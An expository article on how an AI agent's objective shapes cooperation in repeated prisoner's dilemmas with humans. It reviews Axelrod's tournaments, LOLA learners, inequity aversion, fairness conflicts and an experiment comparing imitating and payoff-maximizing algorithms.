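# How an AI agent's objective shapes cooperation in repeated games with humans

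## Repeated games, reciprocity, and the difference between an objective and a strategy

A repeated game is one that the same players play many times, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Economists, psychologists and biologists use such games to study cooperation between parties who have no contract or referee. Since the 1970s, some experimenters have paired a person with a computer program instead of another person. In recent work the program is often an AI agent, meaning software that a designer trains or instructs to pursue a goal by choosing its own moves. The goal might be to maximize the agent's own payoff, to maximize the pair's total payoff, to split the payoff equally, or to finish ahead of the partner. The human player sees only the agent's moves, and agents with quite different goals can make the same moves.

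### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose, at the same time and without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The story about two prisoners came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

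| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better, and nothing about the other's character or intelligence.

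Together, the two players earn 6 points a round when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both defect. If they took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation, so they earn the most together by cooperating every round.

### What repetition changes

When another round is coming, a player can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. A player who gains 2 points by defecting now may therefore lose more than 2 points later. Whether the threat of retaliation deters defection depends partly on what the players know about the end of the game.

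Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100, they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Real players mostly ignore it. In long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues offered one explanation in 1982. If a player believes the partner might follow a simple reciprocating rule, cooperating until shortly before the end can be rational, even if that belief is false.

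The usual way to remove the known last round is to end the game at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ, so its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, which means an expected game of two rounds or longer. If the partner punishes less severely, δ must be higher. For example, if the partner retaliates for only one round and the offender returns to cooperating in that round, earning 0, the comparison is between 5 + 0 and 3 + 3δ, so δ must be at least 2/3.

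None of this makes cooperation the predicted outcome. The folk theorem states, roughly, that when δ is high enough, the players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than permanent mutual defection would. Each player threatens to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern. Mutual cooperation in every round qualifies, and so does mutual cooperation in half of them. An arrangement in which A always cooperates and B defects every fourth round also qualifies. A then averages 2.25 points a round and B averages 3.5, but A still does better by accepting this than by triggering permanent mutual defection, which yields 1 point a round. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

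Theory allows nearly any outcome, so we need evidence of how people actually behave to judge which outcomes are likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and estimated how often people cooperate in the opening round. For one set of payoffs, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased predicted cooperation only from 49% to 62% among people in their first repeated game. By their fifteenth, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%. With experience, people learned to cooperate when the game was likely to continue and to stop cooperating when it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette warn, however, that most people will not necessarily cooperate just because a cooperative equilibrium exists. Cooperation rates are high only where cooperating is still a good bet for someone unsure of what the partner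 will do.

### Six strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Six strategies recur in the literature. The table lists the moves each would make over seven rounds against a partner who plays C C D C D C C (C for cooperate, D for defect) regardless of how the player responds.

| Strategy | Rule | Moves | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D D | 27 |
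| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C C | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | C C C D C D C | 19 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but sometimes let a defection pass | C C C D/C C D/C C | 15 to 19 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner's first defection, then defect for good | C C C D D D D | 22 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first, repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, change it if it earned 1 or 0 | C C C D D C C | 18 |

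No strategy is best against every partner. Always defect scores highest here only because this partner never reacts. Against grim trigger, it would earn 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the next six, for a total of 11, while an unconditional cooperator would earn 21.

Tit-for-tat is the standard example of reciprocity, or conditional cooperation: cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not. The generous version exists because players make mistakes, and two strict copyists can go on echoing a single accidental defection. How much should it forgive? A formula due to Per Molander gives the rate at which generous players score as high as they can with one another, on the condition that stingier strategies earn no more against them than tit-for-tat earns against them. With the payoffs above it is the smaller of 1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) and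 (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), which is one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the formula but puts the result at 25%.)

### How tit-for-tat won without winning

Tit-for-tat owes its fame to two computer tournaments. For the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504. Axelrod then published the results and invited new programs for a second tournament, reported in *More Effective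 Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). All 62 entrants could study the first tournament's results, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat won the first tournament even though it can never outscore a partner. It never defects first, so it falls 5 points behind when a partner defects against its cooperation. It then defects until the partner cooperates again, which wins back the 5 points, so the gap is always either zero or five. Tit-for-tat lost to one of the sneakier entries by 225 points to 230, but both programs fell far short of the 600 points each would have earned from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat scored 600 with most of the other "nice" programs, the ones that never defected first. The eight nice programs, including tit-for-tat, took the top eight places.

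Axelrod ranked the programs in his first tournament by points. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-ranked them by matches won. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) Tit-for-tat, which won no matches, dropped from first place to last. The program with the most wins, twelve, had finished among the bottom five on points, and overall the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. From the descriptions of the entries, Rapoport and colleagues judge that most were built to beat the partner, although the instructions were to score points. If that is right, many of the experts pursued an objective that the tournament did not reward.

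Tit-for-tat's victory also depended on which programs it played against. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate relative, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. The field suited both strategies because programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, since many entrants had written theirs with tit-for-tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues widened the field to 272 strategies, tit-for-tat fell out of the top sixteen, and strategies tuned by learning algorithms took most of the leading places. These leaders cooperated with one another but exploited weaker programs. Axelrod's advice to be nice, quick to retaliate and quick to forgive still describes his own tournaments reasonably well, but it doesn't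 work as a recipe for every setting.

### Objective, strategy and belief

An objective is the quantity that a designer builds or trains an agent to maximize. Programmers call it a reward function. Every program in Axelrod's tournaments officially had the same objective, total points, but the entries ranged from a four-line program that copied its partner's last move to programs that estimated the partner's habits. Later programs went further. Adaptive Pavlov, which won a 2005 tournament, played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the partner's replies to guess which familiar strategy it was facing, and then switched to the best response.

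An agent's best response depends on its partner's strategy, even when its objective is fixed. Consider an agent that wants only its own points, in a game with δ = 0.9 and against a partner whose strategy it knows. It should defect in every round against an unconditional cooperator, earning 5 points each time. It should cooperate in every round against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because 0.9 is above both of the thresholds worked out earlier. It should also defect in every round against win-stay lose-shift. This earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as cooperation, but the 5 comes first and the game may stop at any time. An observer who saw the agent play only against tit-for-tat would think it was committed to cooperating.

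A single move does not reveal an agent's objective. An agent may open with cooperation because it wants the largest joint total, wants equal earnings, or expects its partner to repay it. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead might also cooperate for 99 rounds of a 100-round game and defect in the last. Likewise, an agent may defect out of greed, to punish its partner, or to restore equality after a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar observation about a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves before the other. Cooperation by the first mover looks generous or calculated, while cooperation by the second looks fair, even though the payoffs are the same.

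Cooperation also depends on what the human believes about the agent's objective and strategy. A person who thinks the agent will cooperate no matter what has a selfish reason to defect, while a person who thinks it is playing tit-for-tat has a selfish reason to cooperate. Play may never correct a mistaken belief, because five of the six strategies in the table produce the same unbroken run of C against someone who always cooperates. The person could defect once to find out more, but if the agent is playing grim trigger, that would end cooperation for good.

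Experiments can easily change several of these things at once. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran one of the first studies of the continuation probability (δ), with people playing against a pre-programmed strategy. Opening cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895, well below the levels that Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate for newcomers in later experiments. The reward was also unusual, because the experimenters gave a prize to the best player instead of paying everyone by points. The low cooperation might therefore reflect how people treated a programmed partner, or the reason the prize gave them to play for rank.

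## What different objectives recommend against the same partner

The prize in Roth and Murnighan's experiment rewarded rank instead of points, and that change alone can reverse the best way to play. In the following example, only the agent's objective varies. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. The agent knows all of this.

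Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so the agent is always facing a partner that is about to cooperate or one that is about to defect. If the agent's objective adds up a score for each round, the agent can do no better than choose one move for each situation and stick to it. That leaves three ways to play: cooperate in every round, defect in every round, or alternate, starting with a defection.

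### Own payoff, joint payoff and the lead

An agent that maximizes its own points should defect throughout when δ is below 1/4, alternate when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperate throughout when δ is higher. Alternating earns 5/(1 − δ²) in expectation, which beats constant defection once δ is above 1/4. As worked out earlier, steady cooperation is at least as good as constant defection when δ is 1/2 or more, and at least as good as alternating when δ is 2/3 or more.

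An agent that maximizes the pair's total does best against tit-for-tat by always cooperating, at every δ, because cooperating always raises the round's total, from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. But if a person defects in every round, cooperating gives the person 5 points each time and the agent 0. Within any one round, the agent still does better by its own objective if it cooperates, because that objective counts the person's points as fully as the agent's.

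A far-sighted agent with this objective might still retaliate. Suppose a single defection would bring an exploiting partner back to cooperation for good. Retaliating lowers the pair's total by 3 points in that round (2 instead of 5) and adds 1 point in each later round (6 instead of 5). This is worthwhile if δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 3, that is, if δ is above 3/4. But the agent has to know that the partner would respond this way, and an agent that considers only the current round will never learn this because it never retaliates.

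An agent that maximizes its own payoff minus the partner's scores 0 for mutual cooperation or mutual defection, 5 for exploiting the partner, and −5 for being exploited. Defecting is better by 5 whatever the partner does. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection gains a lead of 5 in the first round and keeps it, while alternating gives the lead back every second round. Constant defection is best at every δ, however long the expected game, because one player's lead is always the other's deficit and the two have nothing to gain together.

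The table shows what each course of play earns on average when δ is 0.9, for an expected game of ten rounds.

| Reply to tit-for-tat | Agent's points | Partner's points | Joint points | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 26.3 | 23.7 | 50 | 2.6 |
| Defect in every round | 14 | 9 | 23 | 5 |

The agent that maximizes its lead gives up 16 of its own points to finish 5 ahead.

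### Inequity aversion

All three objectives add the agent's own payoff to w times the partner's, with w equal to 0, 1 or −1. Psychologists call this weight a player's social value orientation. In a single round, no value of w makes an agent prefer both to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Cooperating with a cooperator requires 3 + 3w to be at least 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Defecting against a defector requires 1 + w to be at least 5w, so w can be no more than 1/4.

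The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different kind of objective in 1999, in which the partner's payoff matters only through the gap between the two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give the formula for any number of players. For two players, with payoffs x for the agent and y for the partner, it reduces to

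U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

The parameter α sets how much the agent loses from being behind, and β sets how much it loses from being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is usually larger, though later evidence on people is mixed.

With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the agent and exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, which is no more than 3 if β is at least 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects however small α is. An agent with β of at least 0.4 therefore cooperates with tit-for-tat at every δ, even in a game that is sure to end after one round, but stops cooperating with a partner who always defects.

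This works reliably only if the agent can predict its partner's move. The two players choose at the same time, so an agent that wrongly expects cooperation can be exploited. When α and β are both 0.5, an agent playing a single round should cooperate only if it believes the probability that its partner will cooperate is at least 7/8. Two such agents can therefore both defect, each correctly expecting the other to do so.

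A weaker aversion also helps by lowering the δ that cooperation requires. With α and β both at 0.2, the agent cooperates with tit-for-tat when δ is at least 1/3, compared with 2/3 for a purely self-interested agent. *Patience or Fairness?* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2012) shows that, in general, concern for fairness can substitute for patience in sustaining cooperation. It also shows that players can sustain cooperation under a wider range of conditions when each knows how much the other cares about fairness.

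The analysis so far applies the formula to each round separately. In games that unfold over time, rewards may reach different players at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues had their learning agents compare running totals in which older rewards count less. This can change how an agent responds when its partner defects once against its cooperation and then cooperates again. An agent that compares single rounds goes back to cooperating, while an agent that compares totals is 5 points behind and can close the gap by defecting once.

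The next table sets the four objectives against three partners, for a δ of at least 2/3 and a β above 0.4.

| Objective | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Joint payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own minus partner's | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Inequity aversion | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

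Each row is different, but three of the four agents make the same moves against tit-for-tat, so an observer would have to watch them with several partners to tell them apart. Even then, an agent might have reason to hide its objective. In *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013) analyzed prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length in which one player doesn't know whether the other cares about fairness. In the only kind of equilibrium that survives, a player who doesn't care about fairness cooperates at first to pass for one who does.

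### Why self-interested learners defect

The derivations so far assume that the agent knows its partner's strategy and that this strategy doesn't change. Real agents usually have to learn it, often while their partner is learning too. The outcome then depends on how each learns as well as on what each is trying to maximize.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), using pairs of agents whose objectives included only their own payoffs. Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs were 0 for exploiting the partner, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. The discount factor, which plays the same role as δ, was 0.96, so future rewards counted almost as much as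 present ones.

The ordinary, or "naive", learners started from random strategies. Each repeatedly adjusted its five numbers to raise its own expected payoff, treating the partner's current strategy as fixed. Pairs of these learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Neither learner faced a tit-for-tat partner, with whom a self-interested agent this patient should cooperate. A partner with a random strategy hardly responds to what the agent does, so defecting earns a higher payoff. As both agents shift toward defection, defecting becomes each one's best response to the other.

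Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, keeps the agent's objective the same but changes what the agent takes into account. A naive learner adjusts its strategy, θ₁, to increase its expected payoff, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ is its partner's strategy. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's next update, assuming the partner is a naive learner. That update depends on θ₁, because the partner is adapting to the agent. The LOLA update therefore contains an extra term, which multiplies how much the agent would gain from each possible change in the partner's strategy by how much the agent's own strategy influences that change. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains when its partner cooperates more, and it can push the partner that way by making its own cooperation conditional.

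Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and they learned to play in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. In another set of tests, two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, both did better, with the LOLA learner averaging −1.28 and the naive one −1.54. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each, so a selfish player has reason to use LOLA whichever kind of partner it expects.

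The main version assumes that each agent knows its partner's payoffs and can read the partner's exact strategy as five numbers, which no agent can do with a human. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents estimate the partner's strategy from its moves in a more complex game, the agents still cooperated, but less reliably. They also left open whether a rival that searched more widely, instead of adjusting its strategy in small steps, could exploit a LOLA learner. Successors such as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) have kept the central idea that an agent should account for its effect on what its partner learns.

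Another way to get self-interested learners to cooperate is to change their payoffs from outside. In his thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) added a third agent that watches two learners and rewards or fines them based on how it predicts they will adapt. Learners that would otherwise defect with high probability then cooperated. In some games they kept cooperating after the third agent stopped intervening, while in others they needed continued rewards and fines.

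### When two ideas of fairness conflict

There is more than one reasonable idea of fairness, which complicates replacing selfish objectives with fair ones. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff and gives both players the same amount, so a player who cares about either will aim for it. In less symmetrical games, the outcome with the largest total may not be the most equal one.

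*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert, and they earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the larger total, 5 rather than 4, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a shared coin to decide between the concerts gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This maximizes the product of the two expected payoffs, a third standard with a long history in bargaining theory.

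Suppose the row agent aims for equality and the column agent for the largest total. The row agent chooses Stravinsky, the column agent chooses Bach, and both get nothing. Each is holding out for the concert that would benefit the other more.

To test how much this matters, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as would happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. Some agents used LOLA, and others used a learned form of tit-for-tat, which follows a cooperative plan chosen by some standard of fairness and punishes departures from that plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated. In games where standards of fairness conflict, they did slightly worse even when they shared a standard, and much worse when they did not.

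In one of these games, players collect coins on a grid, and the most productive joint plan favors one of them. Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0 to 1 by whichever standard made the result look better. Two tit-for-tat agents that both maximized the total scored 0.82. Pairing one of these agents with an agent that penalized inequality scored 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because the conflict arises only when the equality-minded agent is in the weaker position. It then takes extra coins as compensation, and its partner punishes this as defection.

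As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts several standards. If its partner seems to be following another acceptable standard, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behavior that fits none of them. Replacing one of the two agents in the failing pair with a flexible one raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. But a flexible agent ends up playing by the standard of a partner that accepts only one, so developers have some reason to build inflexible agents.

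### Evolution among learning rules

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) examines whether selfish learners, which do so badly together, would survive in competition with learners that have another objective. It compares selfish learning with a rule called fairness-mediated team learning. The main test was a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 point so that the partner gains 2. As in the LOLA experiments, a strategy consisted of five probabilities. At each learning step, a player considered a small random change to its strategy. The selfish learner accepted the change only if it raised its own payoff.

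When the two players' average payoffs were close, the team learner mostly accepted a change only if it raised the pair's total. As the gap between them grew, it became more likely to accept a change only if it narrowed that gap. The probability of using the total was exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the current gap in average payoff and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ at 0.1, the value for this game, that probability is 1 when the players are level, 0.61 when the gap is 0.1 points a round, and about 0.01 when the gap is 0.3.

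In 100,000 simulated pairings from random starting points, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. When McAvoy and colleagues replaced one of the two selfish players with a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating, even when both players started out always defecting. When both always defect, their scores are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It loses points by doing so, and as its score falls behind its partner's, it favors changes that close the gap. These changes lead it to cooperate conditionally. Once its cooperation depends on its partner's, the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

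The team learner needs both of its aims, a higher total payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that pursued only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected, as with the joint-payoff agent described earlier. A learner that pursued only equality tended to reach equal but low payoffs. Pairing a selfish learner with one that combined equality and self-interest worked about as badly as pairing two selfish learners. The team learner also has no built-in preference for mutual cooperation. When McAvoy and colleagues changed the payoffs so that taking turns exploiting each other earned more than mutual cooperation, pairs with one team learner usually learned to alternate, while selfish pairs typically failed to cooperate at all.

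McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete in a large population, where a rule spreads if its users earn more than average. The result depended on how long players had to learn before their earnings counted. Selfish learning won with fewer than about 20 learning steps, while team learning took over after about 60, even if only one player in a thousand used it at first. In a mixed pair, the selfish learner always earned at least as much as the team learner. Selfish learning still died out when players had longer to learn, because selfish learners earn so little from one another. Team learning's success resembles that of tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring its opponent in any match.

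This does not make the team learner best in general. McAvoy and colleagues tested it against very few alternatives, and they tuned σ for each game, though a single value gave similar results. Selfish learning could survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total, even if they divide it unequally. In the stag hunt, where cooperating pays only if both players do it, even two team learners sometimes got stuck because neither could raise the total alone.

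McAvoy and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. Some students faced an extortionate program and others a generous one. Both programs used zero-determinant strategies, which enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. Students earned the most by cooperating in every round, and the gain from cooperating more was the same against both programs. But full cooperation led to equal payoffs with the generous program and very unequal ones with the extortionate program.

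People who cared only about money should have learned to cooperate equally with the generous and extortionate programs. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3% of the time with the stronger version of each program. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous one and 33.3% with the extortionate one. A simulated team learner showed the same split, but a simulated selfish learner did not.

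The comparison rests on 28 students. Unlike a student partway through 60 rounds, the simulated learner could calculate its long-run payoffs exactly. The extortionate program opened with defection and often failed to reward a student who cooperated alone, so some students may have given up before discovering that cooperation would raise their payoffs. Between human players, generosity measured in a separate task predicts cooperation mainly when δ is too low for a cooperative equilibrium. When such an equilibrium exists, long-run self-interest explains most of the cooperation. But slow learning can't easily explain another finding that McAvoy and colleagues cite, that people who know in advance that their opponent is a computer cooperate as much with the extortionate program as with the generous one.

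## An algorithm that maximises its own payoff, and one that imitates people

When people play against a computer instead of a person, they usually know that their partner is a machine, and the machine usually plays differently from a human. To separate the effects of these two differences, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, built one algorithm that imitated human play and another that maximized its own payoff. They recruited 1,847 participants online and assigned each to play with another participant, the imitator or the maximizer. Before play began, they told participants which kind of partner they would face.

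Each participant played ten repeated games and changed partners between games. In each round, both players earned 90 points if they both cooperated and 40 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 points and the cooperator got 0. A thousand points were worth £1. The continuation probability δ was 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85, for expected lengths of 1.7, 2.2 and 6.7 rounds, and each participant's δ stayed the same in all ten games.

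### When cooperation is worth the risk

Blonski and colleagues chose these values of δ to test a threshold above which people should start to cooperate. The classical threshold is the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. For these payoffs it is 30/80, or 0.375, using the earlier calculation for a partner known to play grim trigger. That calculation does not use the payoff of 0 for cooperating alone, because a player who is certain that the partner plays grim trigger never expects to receive it.

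A player who is unsure of the partner does have to consider that payoff. Suppose the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. The expected earnings are then:

- from grim trigger, ½ · 90/(1 − δ) + ½ · 40δ/(1 − δ)
- from constant defection, ½ · [120 + 40δ/(1 − δ)] + ½ · 40/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 2(1 − δ) gives 90 + 40δ for grim trigger and 160 − 80δ for constant defection. Grim trigger is at least as good when 120δ ≥ 70, so the threshold δ* is 7/12, or about 0.583.

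The general formula uses payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating alone. The classical threshold is g/(1 + g), and

δ* = (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

Here g is 30/50 = 0.6 and l is 40/50 = 0.8, so the two thresholds are 0.375 and 1.4/2.4 = 7/12. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, they are 0.5 and 0.6.

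δ* is based on risk dominance, a concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed for choosing between equilibria. It makes precise Dal Bó and Fréchette's point that people cooperate when cooperation is a good choice for someone unsure what the partner will do. The same reasoning shows how confident a player must be that the partner is playing grim trigger for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. That confidence is 92% when δ is 0.4, 56% when δ is 0.55, and 14% when δ is 0.85. All three values of δ are above the classical threshold, but only 0.85 is above δ*.

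### Building the imitator and the maximizer

The imitator replayed the choices of participants who had faced other people, without maximizing any quantity. At the start of each game, the program picked one of these participants at random from those who had played with the same δ. In each round, it chose at random from the moves that person had made after exactly the same history. If the person had cooperated on three of four such occasions, the imitator cooperated with a probability of 75%. If the person had never faced that history, the program matched only the previous round, and if there was still no match, it used other participants' choices after the same kind of round.

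The maximizer learned by trial and error. Blonski and colleagues used Expected SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method, and let the algorithm condition its move on 17 states. One state was the opening round. The other 16 combined the four possible outcomes of the first round with the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For each state s and move a, the algorithm kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the payoff still to come. After each round it updated the estimate:

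Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [payoff this round + δ · expected Q in the next state].

The learning rate α, which started at 0.05, determined how much each new result changed the estimate. The algorithm began by choosing moves at random and increasingly favored those with higher estimates, until its strategy stopped changing. Blonski and colleagues tried versions with up to 65 states and kept the one that earned the most.

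The maximizer trained only against the imitator, so it learned the best reply to people who knew they were playing with other people.

### Opening moves

The maximizer never opened with cooperation when δ was 0.4 or 0.55 and always did when δ was 0.85, as δ* predicts, although nobody had programmed the threshold into it. The confidence levels above suggest why. With δ at 0.55, cooperation earns more than defection only if at least 56% of partners play grim trigger. People opened with cooperation about half the time, and presumably not all of them would have reciprocated reliably. With δ at 0.85, the required share was 14%, and about three quarters of people opened with cooperation.

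Three values of δ, however, are too few to show where the maximizer starts cooperating, since starting at 0.6 or at 0.8 would have produced the same result. Blonski and colleagues preregistered tests of two values above δ* but ran only one. The data do rule out the classical threshold as a description of what the maximizer did.

The next table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game. It leaves out each participant's first three games, which Blonski and colleagues treated as practice.

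| δ | Against a person | Against the imitator | Against the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

Across the two values of δ below δ*, people opened with cooperation in 47% of games against people, 28% against the imitator and 9% against the maximizer. Opening moves are useful to compare because they depend less on the partner's replies. The economists Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predict cooperation with a model in which the payoffs, δ and a player's experience affect only the opening move, and later moves depend on what has happened in the game so far.

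Raising δ from below the threshold to above it increased opening cooperation by 29 percentage points against people, 37 against the imitator and 48 against the maximizer. Blonski and colleagues conclude that people become more predictable when they face a payoff maximizer. The experiment's setup partly produces this result, because the maximizer followed the threshold perfectly. Anyone who learned to match its opening moves would therefore follow the threshold too.

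### Why the maximizer finished behind

The results look different in points per round:

| δ | Person against person | Person / imitator | Person / maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 / 46.2 | 37.1 / 47.2 |
| 0.55 | 61.4 | 64.5 / 47.1 | 37.4 / 45.2 |
| 0.85 | 69.6 | 66.3 / 63.4 | 87.4 / 56.1 |

At the two lower values of δ, the maximizer defected and earned more than its human partners. When δ was 0.85, people earned 87.4 points a round against it, while it earned 56.1. The two players' payoffs in a round differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and then by 120 points. The average gap of 31.3 points therefore means that rounds in which only the person defected were about 26 percentage points more common than rounds in which only the maximizer did.

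This is compatible with the maximizer's objective, which included its own payoff but not its partner's. An agent built to maximize its lead over its partner would have defected instead. In simulated games against the imitator with δ at 0.85, the maximizer earned more than an imitator would have in its place, mainly by cooperating more, which raised its partner's payoff even more.

The maximizer's strategy was the best one against the imitator, but evidently not against real people. Against people, the imitator earned more than the maximizer when δ was 0.85 (63.4 vs. 56.1) and slightly more when δ was 0.55. The maximizer earned more only when δ was 0.4, by one point.

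One reason is that the imitator carried nothing over between games, so it began each one as willing to cooperate as before, however often the maximizer had defected in training. Human participants did learn between games, and with δ below the threshold, their opening cooperation with the maximizer had almost vanished by the tenth game. Blonski and colleagues also found that, against human partners, people who made their own decisions earned more than either algorithm at every δ. That comparison doesn't measure skill alone, because the human partners knew whether they were facing a person or a machine.

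### The stated objective and the observed behavior

The imitator opened with cooperation about as often as people did with one another, yet people cooperated with it less. This difference may not isolate the machine penalty, the drop in human cooperation when the partner is known to be a machine, because only human partners received their earnings. The algorithms' earnings stayed in the experimenters' budget, and the instructions did not mention them.

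In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people in other games treat a machine more generously when they know that a person will receive its earnings than when they know that nobody will. People who are told nothing about who gets the earnings tend to form beliefs that favor themselves. In one test, participants decided how much money to give a machine partner. Telling them that a person would receive the machine's payoff almost doubled their willingness to share, compared with telling them nothing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page on the study. People may therefore have cooperated less with the imitator partly because no person received its earnings. Paying those earnings to another participant would have tested this.

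The comparison between the two algorithms has a different problem. Participants who faced the maximizer were told that it was pursuing its own profit, but it also played differently from the imitator. When δ was below the threshold, the maximizer defected in the first round of every game, and people would probably have learned to defect against it whatever they were told about its goal.

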